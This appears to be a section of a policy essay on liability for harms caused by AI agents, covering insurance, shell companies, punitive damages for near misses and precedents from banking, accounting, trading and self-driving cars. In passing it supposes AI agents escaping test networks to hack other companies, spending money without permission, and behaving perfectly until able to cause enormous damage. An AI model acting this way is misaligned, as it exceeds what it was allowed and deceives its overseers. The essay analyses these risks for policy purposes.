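Polinsky and Shavell would let firms indemnify employees, provided the firm and the employee together are liable for the full harm. The firm will then reimburse its staff only if the benefit of relieving them of risk outweighs the cost of extra accidents. But this argument doesn't apply to the company with $50 million, because it pays for only a quarter of the harm and leaves the victims with the rest. Legislators could therefore ban indemnity for officers of companies that lack enough assets or insurance, and let other companies make their own arrangements. The Soviet Union went much further and barred all liability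 insurance. Shavell writes that it apparently feared insurance would weaken deterrence.

### Shell companies, contracts and foreign courts

A rich company can make itself judgment-proof on purpose. Suppose a parent with $1 billion moves its hacking tests into a subsidiary with $20 million, and the subsidiary spends nothing on safety. The group's expected cost falls from $8 million to $2 million, while the cost to society rises from $8 million to $20 million.

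New York taxi owners limited their liability by dividing their fleets among small companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured by a cab sued William Carlton, who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. Each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. New York's highest court held that dividing a business in this way was not enough to make the owner personally liable, and that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

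Shavell suggests making other parties liable if they have assets and can control the risk. For AI agents, a statute could make a parent company liable whenever it supplied the model, chose the tests or could have stopped the agents. US law already does something similar in pollution cases. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself, but not just because it owns the polluting subsidiary. Under a control test, a pension fund with 1 per cent of the shares would owe nothing. That seems right, because the fund couldn't have inspected the network.

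Contracts that shift liability weaken the incentive for safety less when every party can pay damages. If a rich laboratory gets a rich software firm to take over its liability, the firm will want a safer model or a lower price in return. If the software firm has only $20 million, its promise is worth at most $20 million, but the laboratory still has a reason to be careful if it owes victims the rest. These contracts weaken the incentive most when the law also releases the laboratory from liability. Disclaimers give AI companies only limited protection. One reader of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* predicted that companies would make users sign them. Another replied that a disclaimer can bind users but not the strangers whom their agents injure.

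The same discussion identified another way a developer could avoid liability. If only the company running a model is liable, the developer might look for ways to sell the weights instead of access, so that its customers would run the model and bear the risk. The author thought many customers would still pay a developer to take the risk for them. That depends on the price. Making developers share liability would make selling weights less attractive.

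A company can also move abroad, or keep its money there. Only the assets that the victim's courts can reach matter in the model, so a foreign laboratory with $1 billion at home and $20 million in the US may behave like the company with $20 million. The US has no general treaty on enforcing court judgments, so a Californian victim may have to persuade a foreign court to collect the debt. Moving doesn't help a company that earns most of its revenue from American customers, since a court can order those customers or their banks to hand over what they owe the company. A state could require other companies to have insurance or pay a deposit before they sell agents to its residents.

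### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

The company with $50 million won't buy full insurance voluntarily. If it spends $6 million on safety, a fair premium for $200 million of cover is $2 million, so its total is $8 million, twice what it expects to lose without insurance. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

The law can make the company buy the insurance anyway. If the insurer can see how much the company spends on safety, it will charge $20 million, $8 million or $2 million accordingly. The company then faces the same totals as society, so it spends $6 million on safety. Even the company with $20 million does so, since it can afford $8 million. But if the insurer can't see the spending and charges everyone the same, the company saves nothing by spending more on safety. It therefore spends nothing, and the insurer has to charge $20 million.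 The company with $50 million would then be less careful with compulsory insurance than with none.

The alternative is to let only companies with enough money run dangerous agents. In this example, a company needs about $134 million in assets before it would choose the $6 million precautions. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out parties with few assets who ought to take part. A small security firm that could easily pay $8 million for precautions and insurance might be unable to raise $134 million.

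The table shows what companies of different sizes would spend on safety under each rule, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Assets of 200 or more | Assets of 120 | Assets of 50 | Assets of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence, if the court sees all spending | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Strict liability | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strict liability, with a 25% chance of having to pay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
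| Compulsory insurance, priced by safety spending | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Compulsory insurance at a flat price | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cannot afford it |
| Minimum capital of 134 | 6 | Shut out | Shut out | Shut out |

Like flat-price insurance, a public compensation fund wouldn't reward a company for being careful if every company paid the same levy. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers no-fault funds that would pay victims of AI agents quickly, without deciding who was to blame. They would suit small losses, such as the $31 that OpenAI's Operator agent spent on eggs and delivery without a journalist's permission, because no one would sue over $31. The levy should be higher for companies with more accidents, so that being careful saves them money. Haykel also discusses giving companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits, but a company would then spend only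 enough to pass the audit.

### What insurers cover

Compulsory insurance needs insurers willing to sell it, and many are withdrawing cover for AI. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many losses involving AI because they did not mention it (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" a system that can create content, including text and code.

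Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that an insurance marketplace had counted 4,078 state filings of AI exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. An exclusion might apply to a claim even if AI did only a small part of the job, such as one estimate on a building project. Regulators had not approved any standard product to cover the excluded claims.

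The caterer might have had trouble even under an older policy. Standard US general liability policies cover damage to tangible property, which they define to exclude electronic data, so the venue's deleted bookings probably wouldn't count. The caterer would have to claim under a cyber policy, which typically covers attacks and breaches. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most of these policies are written for a specific security event, such as an employee's unauthorised access to data. But an agent may do the damage with access the company deliberately gave it.

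Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording rather than excluded AI. QBE, for example, says its policies still cover an ordinary cyber incident triggered by AI. But some in the industry are discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many companies at once, and for expensive decisions made by an agent that is working as designed. Specialist insurers such as Armilla cover some other AI risks, including false output and poor performance.

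The liability rule could also affect insurance cover. California doesn't let an insurer pay for a policyholder's own wilful wrongdoing, but does let it pay when an employer is liable only because of what an employee did. If a statute treated an AI agent's deliberate hacking as the company's own deliberate act, the insurer might refuse to pay, and a victim of a small company could get nothing. A rule modelled on an employer's liability for what its employees do would be safer for victims.

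Whether insurance makes agents safer depends on how well insurers can judge the risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million and plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk. If that works, Harbor could charge careful customers less, which is how insurance is meant to encourage safety. An insurer would find it harder to judge a laboratory's tests of a new model, since few people outside the laboratories have the skill. Insurers also have little claims history to use in setting prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines whether insurers could improve safety at the leading developers, proposes making those developers strictly liable for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents. Their liability would be capped, and victims could claim from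 nobody else. The cap would make the risk easier to insure, but a developer would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond it.

### Near misses and uninsurable catastrophes

Some disasters would cost more than any company or insurance policy could pay. Weil would charge companies for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident happens. His online summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, proposes that courts add punitive damages to the victim's compensation when an accident suggests a risk of something much worse. His follow-up, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets the goal that companies should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

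Suppose the hacking agents also have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million, but no court could collect $10 trillion from the company afterwards. If the company has spent $6 million on safety, there is a 1 per cent chance of the ordinary $200 million accident. A court that added $1 billion to the damages for that accident would raise the company's expected payment by 1 per cent of $1 billion, or $10 million, which matches the expected harm from the catastrophe.

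The company has to be able to pay the $1.2 billion. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) notes that Weil would therefore also require liability insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company that underestimates its own risk would then have to persuade an insurer to cover it before training or deploying the model.

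US courts would find this hard to adopt on their own. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $1 billion in the example is five times the compensation, but if the chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, the formula would give $10 billion, or 50 times the compensation.

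Nobody can measure such probabilities reliably. Weil replies in a LawAI commentary that other ways of governing AI face the same difficulty. That is largely true, since a regulator also has to decide which risks are too great. But a regulator can order a sensible precaution without putting a number on the risk, whereas under Weil's formula a tenfold error in the estimate makes the punitive damages ten times too high or too low.

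A company might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training its agents not to attack minor targets while leaving the underlying fault in place. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. He concedes to one reader that his scheme wouldn't work very well if companies expected few near misses. If an agent behaved perfectly until it could do enormous damage, a court would have no earlier accident to punish the company for.

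### Races, bad estimates and nobody left to sue

The simple model ignores competition. Suppose two rich laboratories each choose between spending $2 million and $6 million on safety, and the larger programme takes longer. If only one chooses the larger programme, it loses $5 million of business to the other. When its rival spends $2 million, a laboratory's total cost is $10 million if it also spends $2 million, but $13 million if it spends $6 million. When its rival spends $6 million, a laboratory can reduce its net cost from $8 million to $5 million by spending $2 million and winning the extra business. Each therefore spends $2 million whatever the other does, and both end up with costs of $10 million instead of the $8 million they would each face if both spent $6 million.

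Strict liability for the full harm doesn't end this race. Damages above $300 million would end it, because an escape would then cost a laboratory more than the extra business is worth. Polinsky and Shavell oppose making companies that can't avoid liability pay more than the harm they cause, but their model doesn't include a reward for finishing first. A rule that made both laboratories do the $6 million of work would also end the race, provided a regulator knew what work to require and rivals abroad had to do it too. An essay in Lawfare proposes that the leading AI firms share residual liability, which would give each a stake in its rivals' safety. That would help only if they could see one another's tests, which laboratories have commercial reasons to keep secret.

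The model also assumes that the company knows the probabilities. Suppose a chief executive thinks each chance of an escape is a tenth of its true value. She expects total costs of $2 million, $2.8 million and $6.2 million, so she spends nothing, even though her company is rich and certain to pay. Liability influences spending through executives' beliefs about risk, so it has the least effect on those who most underestimate the danger. An insurer's premium could correct for her error if the insurer estimated the risk more accurately than she did.

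Finally, somebody has to be able to sue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning may protect the company from shareholders who later complain that it hid the danger, but damages can't compensate anyone for extinction. Once a harm exceeds everything a company owns, a larger harm adds nothing to what the company expects to pay. Prison has a similar limit, because it deters only executives who expect courts and prosecutors to be working afterwards. For the largest harms, a rule can affect spending only if it imposes a consequence on the company beforehand, such as an insurance premium, damages for a near miss or a refusal to let it run the agents.

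## How named responsibility has worked in banking, company accounts, trading and self-driving cars

Nobody has yet tried most of these rules on AI companies, but governments have held named people and companies responsible in other industries for years. British banks must record which senior manager answers for which part of the business. In the US, the chief executive of a public company certifies its accounts, and the chief executive of a stockbroking firm certifies the controls on its trading systems. Britain has also passed a law that makes a company, not the person in the seat, answer for how a self-driving car drives.

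| Regime | Who answers | Duty | Main penalties | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers Regime, 2016 | Each senior manager | Take reasonable steps to control one part of the business | Fine, public censure or ban | Two penalties among 30 investigations completed from 2022 to 2024 |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Chief executive and finance chief | Certify the accounts and the controls behind them | Up to 20 years in prison; repayment of bonuses | Few criminal cases |
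| US Market Access Rule, 2010 | The broker, with a yearly certificate from its chief executive | Block mistaken and oversized orders | Fine and censure of the firm | First case in 2013, several since |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | An authorised company | Keep the car driving safely and legally | Fine, or loss of the authorisation | None, because the main scheme has not started |

### Senior managers of British banks

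After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior British bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, quotes the commission's line that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere" in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The regime took effect in March 2016 for 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, and by the end of 2019 it also covered insurers and about 48,000 other firms, according to the FCA.

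Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing what that person answers for. One manager, for example, answers for internal operations and technology. The firm also keeps a map of its management structure, so a regulator investigating a failure can look up who was responsible. The regulators approve senior managers before they start. A new employer must get references covering the previous six years, which makes it harder for someone to hide a bad record when moving to another bank.

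A senior manager must take reasonable steps to control his or her part of the business, and can delegate work but has to supervise it. In April 2018, for example, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without sufficiently checking the basis for them. On that reasoning, the chief executive who certified a test network based on one colleague's report would have to explain why she had not checked the report.

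The original plan was harsher because it presumed a senior manager responsible for a failure unless the manager proved otherwise, much as the failure-to-prevent offence would with an AI company. The government dropped that presumption in October 2015, before the regime began, according to Yonge, Howse and Harding in *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability*. The regulator now has to prove that the manager fell short. Under a separate criminal offence, a senior manager who knowingly takes a risk that brings down a bank can be imprisoned for up to seven years if the manager's conduct was far below what could reasonably be expected. Prosecutors do not appear to have used this offence.

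The FCA rarely penalises senior managers. Its response to a freedom of information request, covering January 2022 to some point in 2024, gives outcomes for 30 investigations of senior managers. Two ended in a fine or public censure, 28 in no formal action and none in a ban. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* counted 68 investigations opened since 2017, with final notices against two people.

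Most of the investigations are also about something other than poor supervision. Only six of the 23 that the FCA had open into senior managers were mainly about a senior manager's failings or about systems and controls. Seven mainly concerned honesty, integrity or reputation, and another four concerned misleading statements or failures to disclose. The best-known fine fits this pattern. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had to pay £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine another bank's chief executive, Carlos Fuenmayor, £99,600 in a case about disclosure to regulators, which he has taken to a tribunal, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* (2026). It seems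 much easier to punish managers for what they said or did than for what they failed to notice, and a rule for AI executives would mostly be about the latter.

### Whether bankers behave differently

The PRA's evaluation is the largest study of the regime. It surveyed 140 firms, and 94 per cent of the senior managers and 96 per cent of the firms that replied said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. They were answering their own regulator, however, and the PRA advised caution. The sample was also less than a tenth of the firms the PRA supervises, as Reid notes in *A recent PRA report on SMCR provides feedback on the regime*. Earlier reviews had similar weaknesses. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* relied on interviews with 45 people at 15 firms, and the FCA did not check their answers against documents.

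Ordinary employees have less reason to praise the regime. In a yearly survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, the share of employees who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is the best British evidence of a change in behaviour, but it is weak, because the survey covered more banks over time and began in the year the regime started, so there is no figure from before it.

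More objective measures give less evidence that the regime has worked. Firms cut managers' bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had added to cuts that earlier pay rules already required. Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 posts in total. Either very few of them misbehaved or firms were reluctant to report it.

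Australia introduced a similar regime for banks in 2018. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, ran a survey and interviewed 41 people at 15 organisations, including executives with named responsibilities and the staff who report to them. They found that executives felt more accountable and became more diligent about risk as a result. This is better evidence than a regulator's own survey because it also traces how the effect happened. But interviews can't show what the same executives would have done without the regime, especially since a public inquiry into misconduct was embarrassing Australian banks at about the same time.

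The British regime began covering banks in 2016 and most smaller firms more than three years later. Researchers could have learned more by comparing the two groups during that gap, but none of the evaluations above did. The comparison would have been imperfect, since banks also faced new pay rules and heavy fines in those years.

If behaviour did change, fear of punishment may not be the main reason. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context (2025)* concludes that the lack of enforcement matters little except for the signal it sends. The PRA describes the regime as mainly a tool for supervisors, who increasingly ask a bank to name the manager who will fix a problem they have found. The manager then has a task and expects a regulator to follow up on it. AI companies that named an officer would not get this benefit unless somebody had the job of following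 up with that officer.

The regime has also produced some evidence on two objections to personal liability. One is that companies will push responsibility down to junior staff. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some firms tried to "juniorise" posts, but that the attempts were not widespread and regulators resisted them. The other is that good candidates will stay away. Most firms told the PRA that they could still recruit the people they needed, although some had trouble hiring from the technology sector. More recently, several firms told the government that the regime puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans.

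### Cutting the paperwork

Employers must also certify each year that a second layer of staff, below the senior managers, are fit for their jobs. Much of the paperwork comes from this layer. The UK government began consulting on the regime in July 2025. Its reply, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), reports that large firms said they make thousands of assessments a year, and that several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Most of the 58 responses came from firms and their trade bodies, which would save money if the requirement were dropped. A small minority argued that certification encourages people below the top level to take responsibility.

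The government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden. Smaller changes to forms, references and record checks mostly took effect on 24 April 2026, under the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). On 22 October the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53 per cent of what they spend on the regime, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). This implies that firms now spend roughly £430 million a year. The regulators hope to apply the changes in the second half of 2027, but the changes depend partly on a bill that was still in the House of Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

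Senior managers would keep their duties, though firms could appoint some of them by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* think this change is risky. After ten years, the government wants to keep the short list of named people and drop most of the certificates for staff below them. An AI statute could do the same from the start, naming the few people who can stop a deployment without requiring a yearly form for every engineer.

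### Certificates for company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed amid accounting frauds. The Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of every company with publicly traded shares to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no seriously misleading statement and presents the company's finances fairly. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls that produce the figures, and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in them and any fraud by managers.

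An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, rising to 20 years and $5 million if the signing was wilful. Prosecutors have seldom built a case around the certificate, partly because an executive who knowingly signs false accounts has usually committed fraud as well.

Prosecutors lost the best-known trial. HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and one of them, Weston Smith, admitted signing a false certificate. Prosecutors then tried the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, whose lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him. In 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. The certificate proved that Scrushy had signed the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. They would face the same difficulty with AI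 executives under a rule against knowing disregard.

Under a civil part of the Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief may have to return a year's bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if they knew nothing about it. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the government had never accused him of taking part in the fraud. This comes close to automatic liability, but it is limited to money earned while the accounts were wrong. A legislature could make an AI company's chief executive return a bonus in the same way after a serious escape.

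Research on the certificates is inconclusive. In June 2002, shortly before the Act passed, regulators ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate, most of them by mid-August. If the signatures had given investors useful information, shares in the companies that signed should have risen relative to the rest. A 2007 study by Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no such rise. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found one for bank holding companies, whose accounts are harder for outsiders to judge. The two results are compatible if a signature is informative only when outsiders can't easily check for themselves, as is certainly the case with an AI laboratory's test network. Both studies measured investors' beliefs, so they don't show whether the accounts improved.

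A 2008 study by Cohen, Dey and Lys estimated how much companies used two kinds of profit manipulation between 1987 and 2005. A company about to miss its profit target by $1 million can record January's sales in December, which changes profit only on paper. Or it can cancel $1 million of research, which is legal and really does raise this year's profit but may hurt the company later. Manipulation on paper had been rising until the Act and then fell, while the legal kind rose. Companies did change their behaviour, but partly by switching to methods that the certificate did not cover. An AI executive who had to certify the security of test networks might likewise run fewer tests, or move risky work to systems that the certificate did not mention.

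Even this study cannot show that certification made the difference, because all public companies had to start signing at about the same time, when auditors had just acquired a new regulator and executives had just seen John Rigas, the founder of the cable company Adelphia, led away in handcuffs. The most convincing research design concerns another part of the Act, which makes managers test their financial controls and report the results. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could wait before complying. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev compared companies near that line and found that those which had to comply reported profits more cautiously, paid their auditors much more and, if they were small, lost market value. Since the companies on both sides of the line were otherwise similar, the rule probably caused the differences. A survey of 217 large companies put the average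 cost of the first year of testing at $4.36 million. There is therefore decent evidence that testing controls improves accounts, though at a high cost, but very little evidence that a chief executive's signature improves them.

### Trading algorithms and Knight Capital

A stockbroker's computers can trade faster than any person can monitor. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange unchecked. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, banned this with the Market Access Rule. The broker's software must check every order before it reaches the exchange and block it if it looks like a mistake or would take the firm or customer over a preset limit. If a customer has a limit of $10 million and sends three orders of $4 million each, the software must block the third. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief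 executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

Knight Capital, a large New Jersey broker, was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. According to the SEC (2013), Knight moved some code in its order-routing software in 2005, which broke a function that the firm no longer used but had left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some customers' orders set off the broken function, which kept sending orders because it could not detect when a customer's order had been filled. In 45 minutes the software sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion it did not own, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it.

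Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm had also reviewed its controls, but this was a clear case of paperwork taking the place of safety work. The SEC found that the review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router went wrong.

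The chief executive's certificate was also defective, though he had not lied. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Correct wording would not have stopped the router. There is no way to tell whether it would have led him to ask more questions before signing.

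Knight paid $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what the failure had already cost it, and had to hire an outside consultant to review its controls. The SEC charged the firm, not its chief executive. In a later case, another firm received a $12.5 million penalty. FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* quotes the SEC as saying that this firm set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". Its chief executive's certificate also broke the Market Access Rule.

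Knight's disaster complicates the economic argument for liability. The firm bore its own trading losses, so it already had a strong reason to prevent them, but its staff had not recognised the danger. A larger fine would probably have made little difference. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a block that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders coming in. Such a block would have worked even if nobody saw the risk. Liability has more to add when agents break into other companies' servers, because the losses fall on strangers. But a rule for agents should probably also require specific automatic limits, such as one that cuts an agent off when it contacts an address outside the test.

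No good study measures how many accidents the Market Access Rule has prevented. Economists have looked mainly at its effects on the speed and cost of trading. Exchanges also began pausing trade in shares whose prices jump too far, so a fall in accidents after 2012 could be due to either change.

### Self-driving cars

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself only if the government has authorised it and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, has agreed to answer for how it drives. This company is likely to be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must show that it is competent, of good repute and financially sound. The financial requirement reduces the risk that the company will be unable to pay for harm it causes.

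Suppose a woman switches on an authorised self-driving system on the motorway, and the car drives at 85 miles an hour in a 70 zone. As the "user-in-charge" under the Act, she commits no speeding offence. The regulator can order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. If the car hits a motorcyclist, an Act of 2018 requires the car's insurer to pay him, without his having to prove whether the software, a sensor or the map was wrong. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

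Despite this protection, the woman still has to insure the car and make sure that any children wear seat belts. If the car asks her to take over and gives her enough time, she becomes responsible for the driving again. The equivalent for an AI agent would be an approval request. The user would be answerable only after the agent had asked clearly and given them a real chance to decide.

The Act reserves its criminal penalties mainly for misleading the regulator, and nobody goes to prison merely because the car drove badly. A company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information. It must also nominate a person to answer for that information, and that person can be prosecuted too. If the deception leads to a death or serious injury, the maximum sentence is 14 years.

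An American case shows why the person in the driver's seat might need protection. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The British Act would not have protected Vasquez, though, because it covers people using an authorised system and she was supervising a test of an unfinished one.

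The scheme has no enforcement record yet. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for small taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Officials still have to settle the detailed safety principles, which must aim for driving at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver's. Studies have found that Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but the British law has never applied to those taxis, so the studies don't show its effects.

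The closest evidence on penalties also comes from the United States. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of leaving the dragging out of its first account. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to a federal regulator. General Motors, which had spent billions of dollars on the taxi service, gave up on it in December 2024. It had several reasons, but losing the permits clearly hurt Cruise more than the fine did.

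### What these regimes rely on, and what AI agents have

| | A licence to lose | A bounded task | Known standards | A regulator with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior bankers | Yes, for the bank and the manager | Partly, one area of the business | Partly, since "reasonable steps" is vague | Yes, through regular supervision |
| Company accounts | Partly, since a company can lose its listing and an officer can be barred | Yes, one set of accounts | Yes, accounting rules | Yes, with outside auditors |
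| Trading algorithms | Yes, the broker's registration | Yes, orders to buy and sell | Yes, limits set in advance | Yes, through inspections and trading records |
| Self-driving cars | Yes, the authorisation | Yes, driving in approved conditions | Still being written | Yes, once the Act is in force |
| AI agents, December 2026 | Generally no | Sometimes | Very few | Limited |

In general, nobody needs a licence to run an AI agent in Britain or the US. A court can order a company to stop doing something, as California wants a judge to do with OpenAI, but that takes a lawsuit. California took Cruise's taxis off the road in only 22 days because it could suspend the company's permits.

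Some agents have a bounded task. The caterer's purchasing agent, with its $2,000 limit, is similar to a trading algorithm, and a shop's software can refuse its orders just as a broker's software can refuse an algorithm's. But an agent told to find out what it can hack is limited only by the network around it.

The largest gap for that kind of agent is the lack of standards. Accountants have rules for when to record a sale, but engineers have no equivalent for containing a model that is good at hacking, because NIST has yet to write the standards that Congress may ask for. A chief executive who certified that the network met "industry standards" would therefore be committing to very little.

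Outsiders are starting to get better access to AI companies and their models. The EU's AI Office can demand documents about the most capable general-purpose models and test the models itself. In the US, outsiders still depend mostly on the company's cooperation, as did the three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. A bank supervisor can come back the following month and ask the named manager whether the problem is fixed, but no official has that job for most AI agents.
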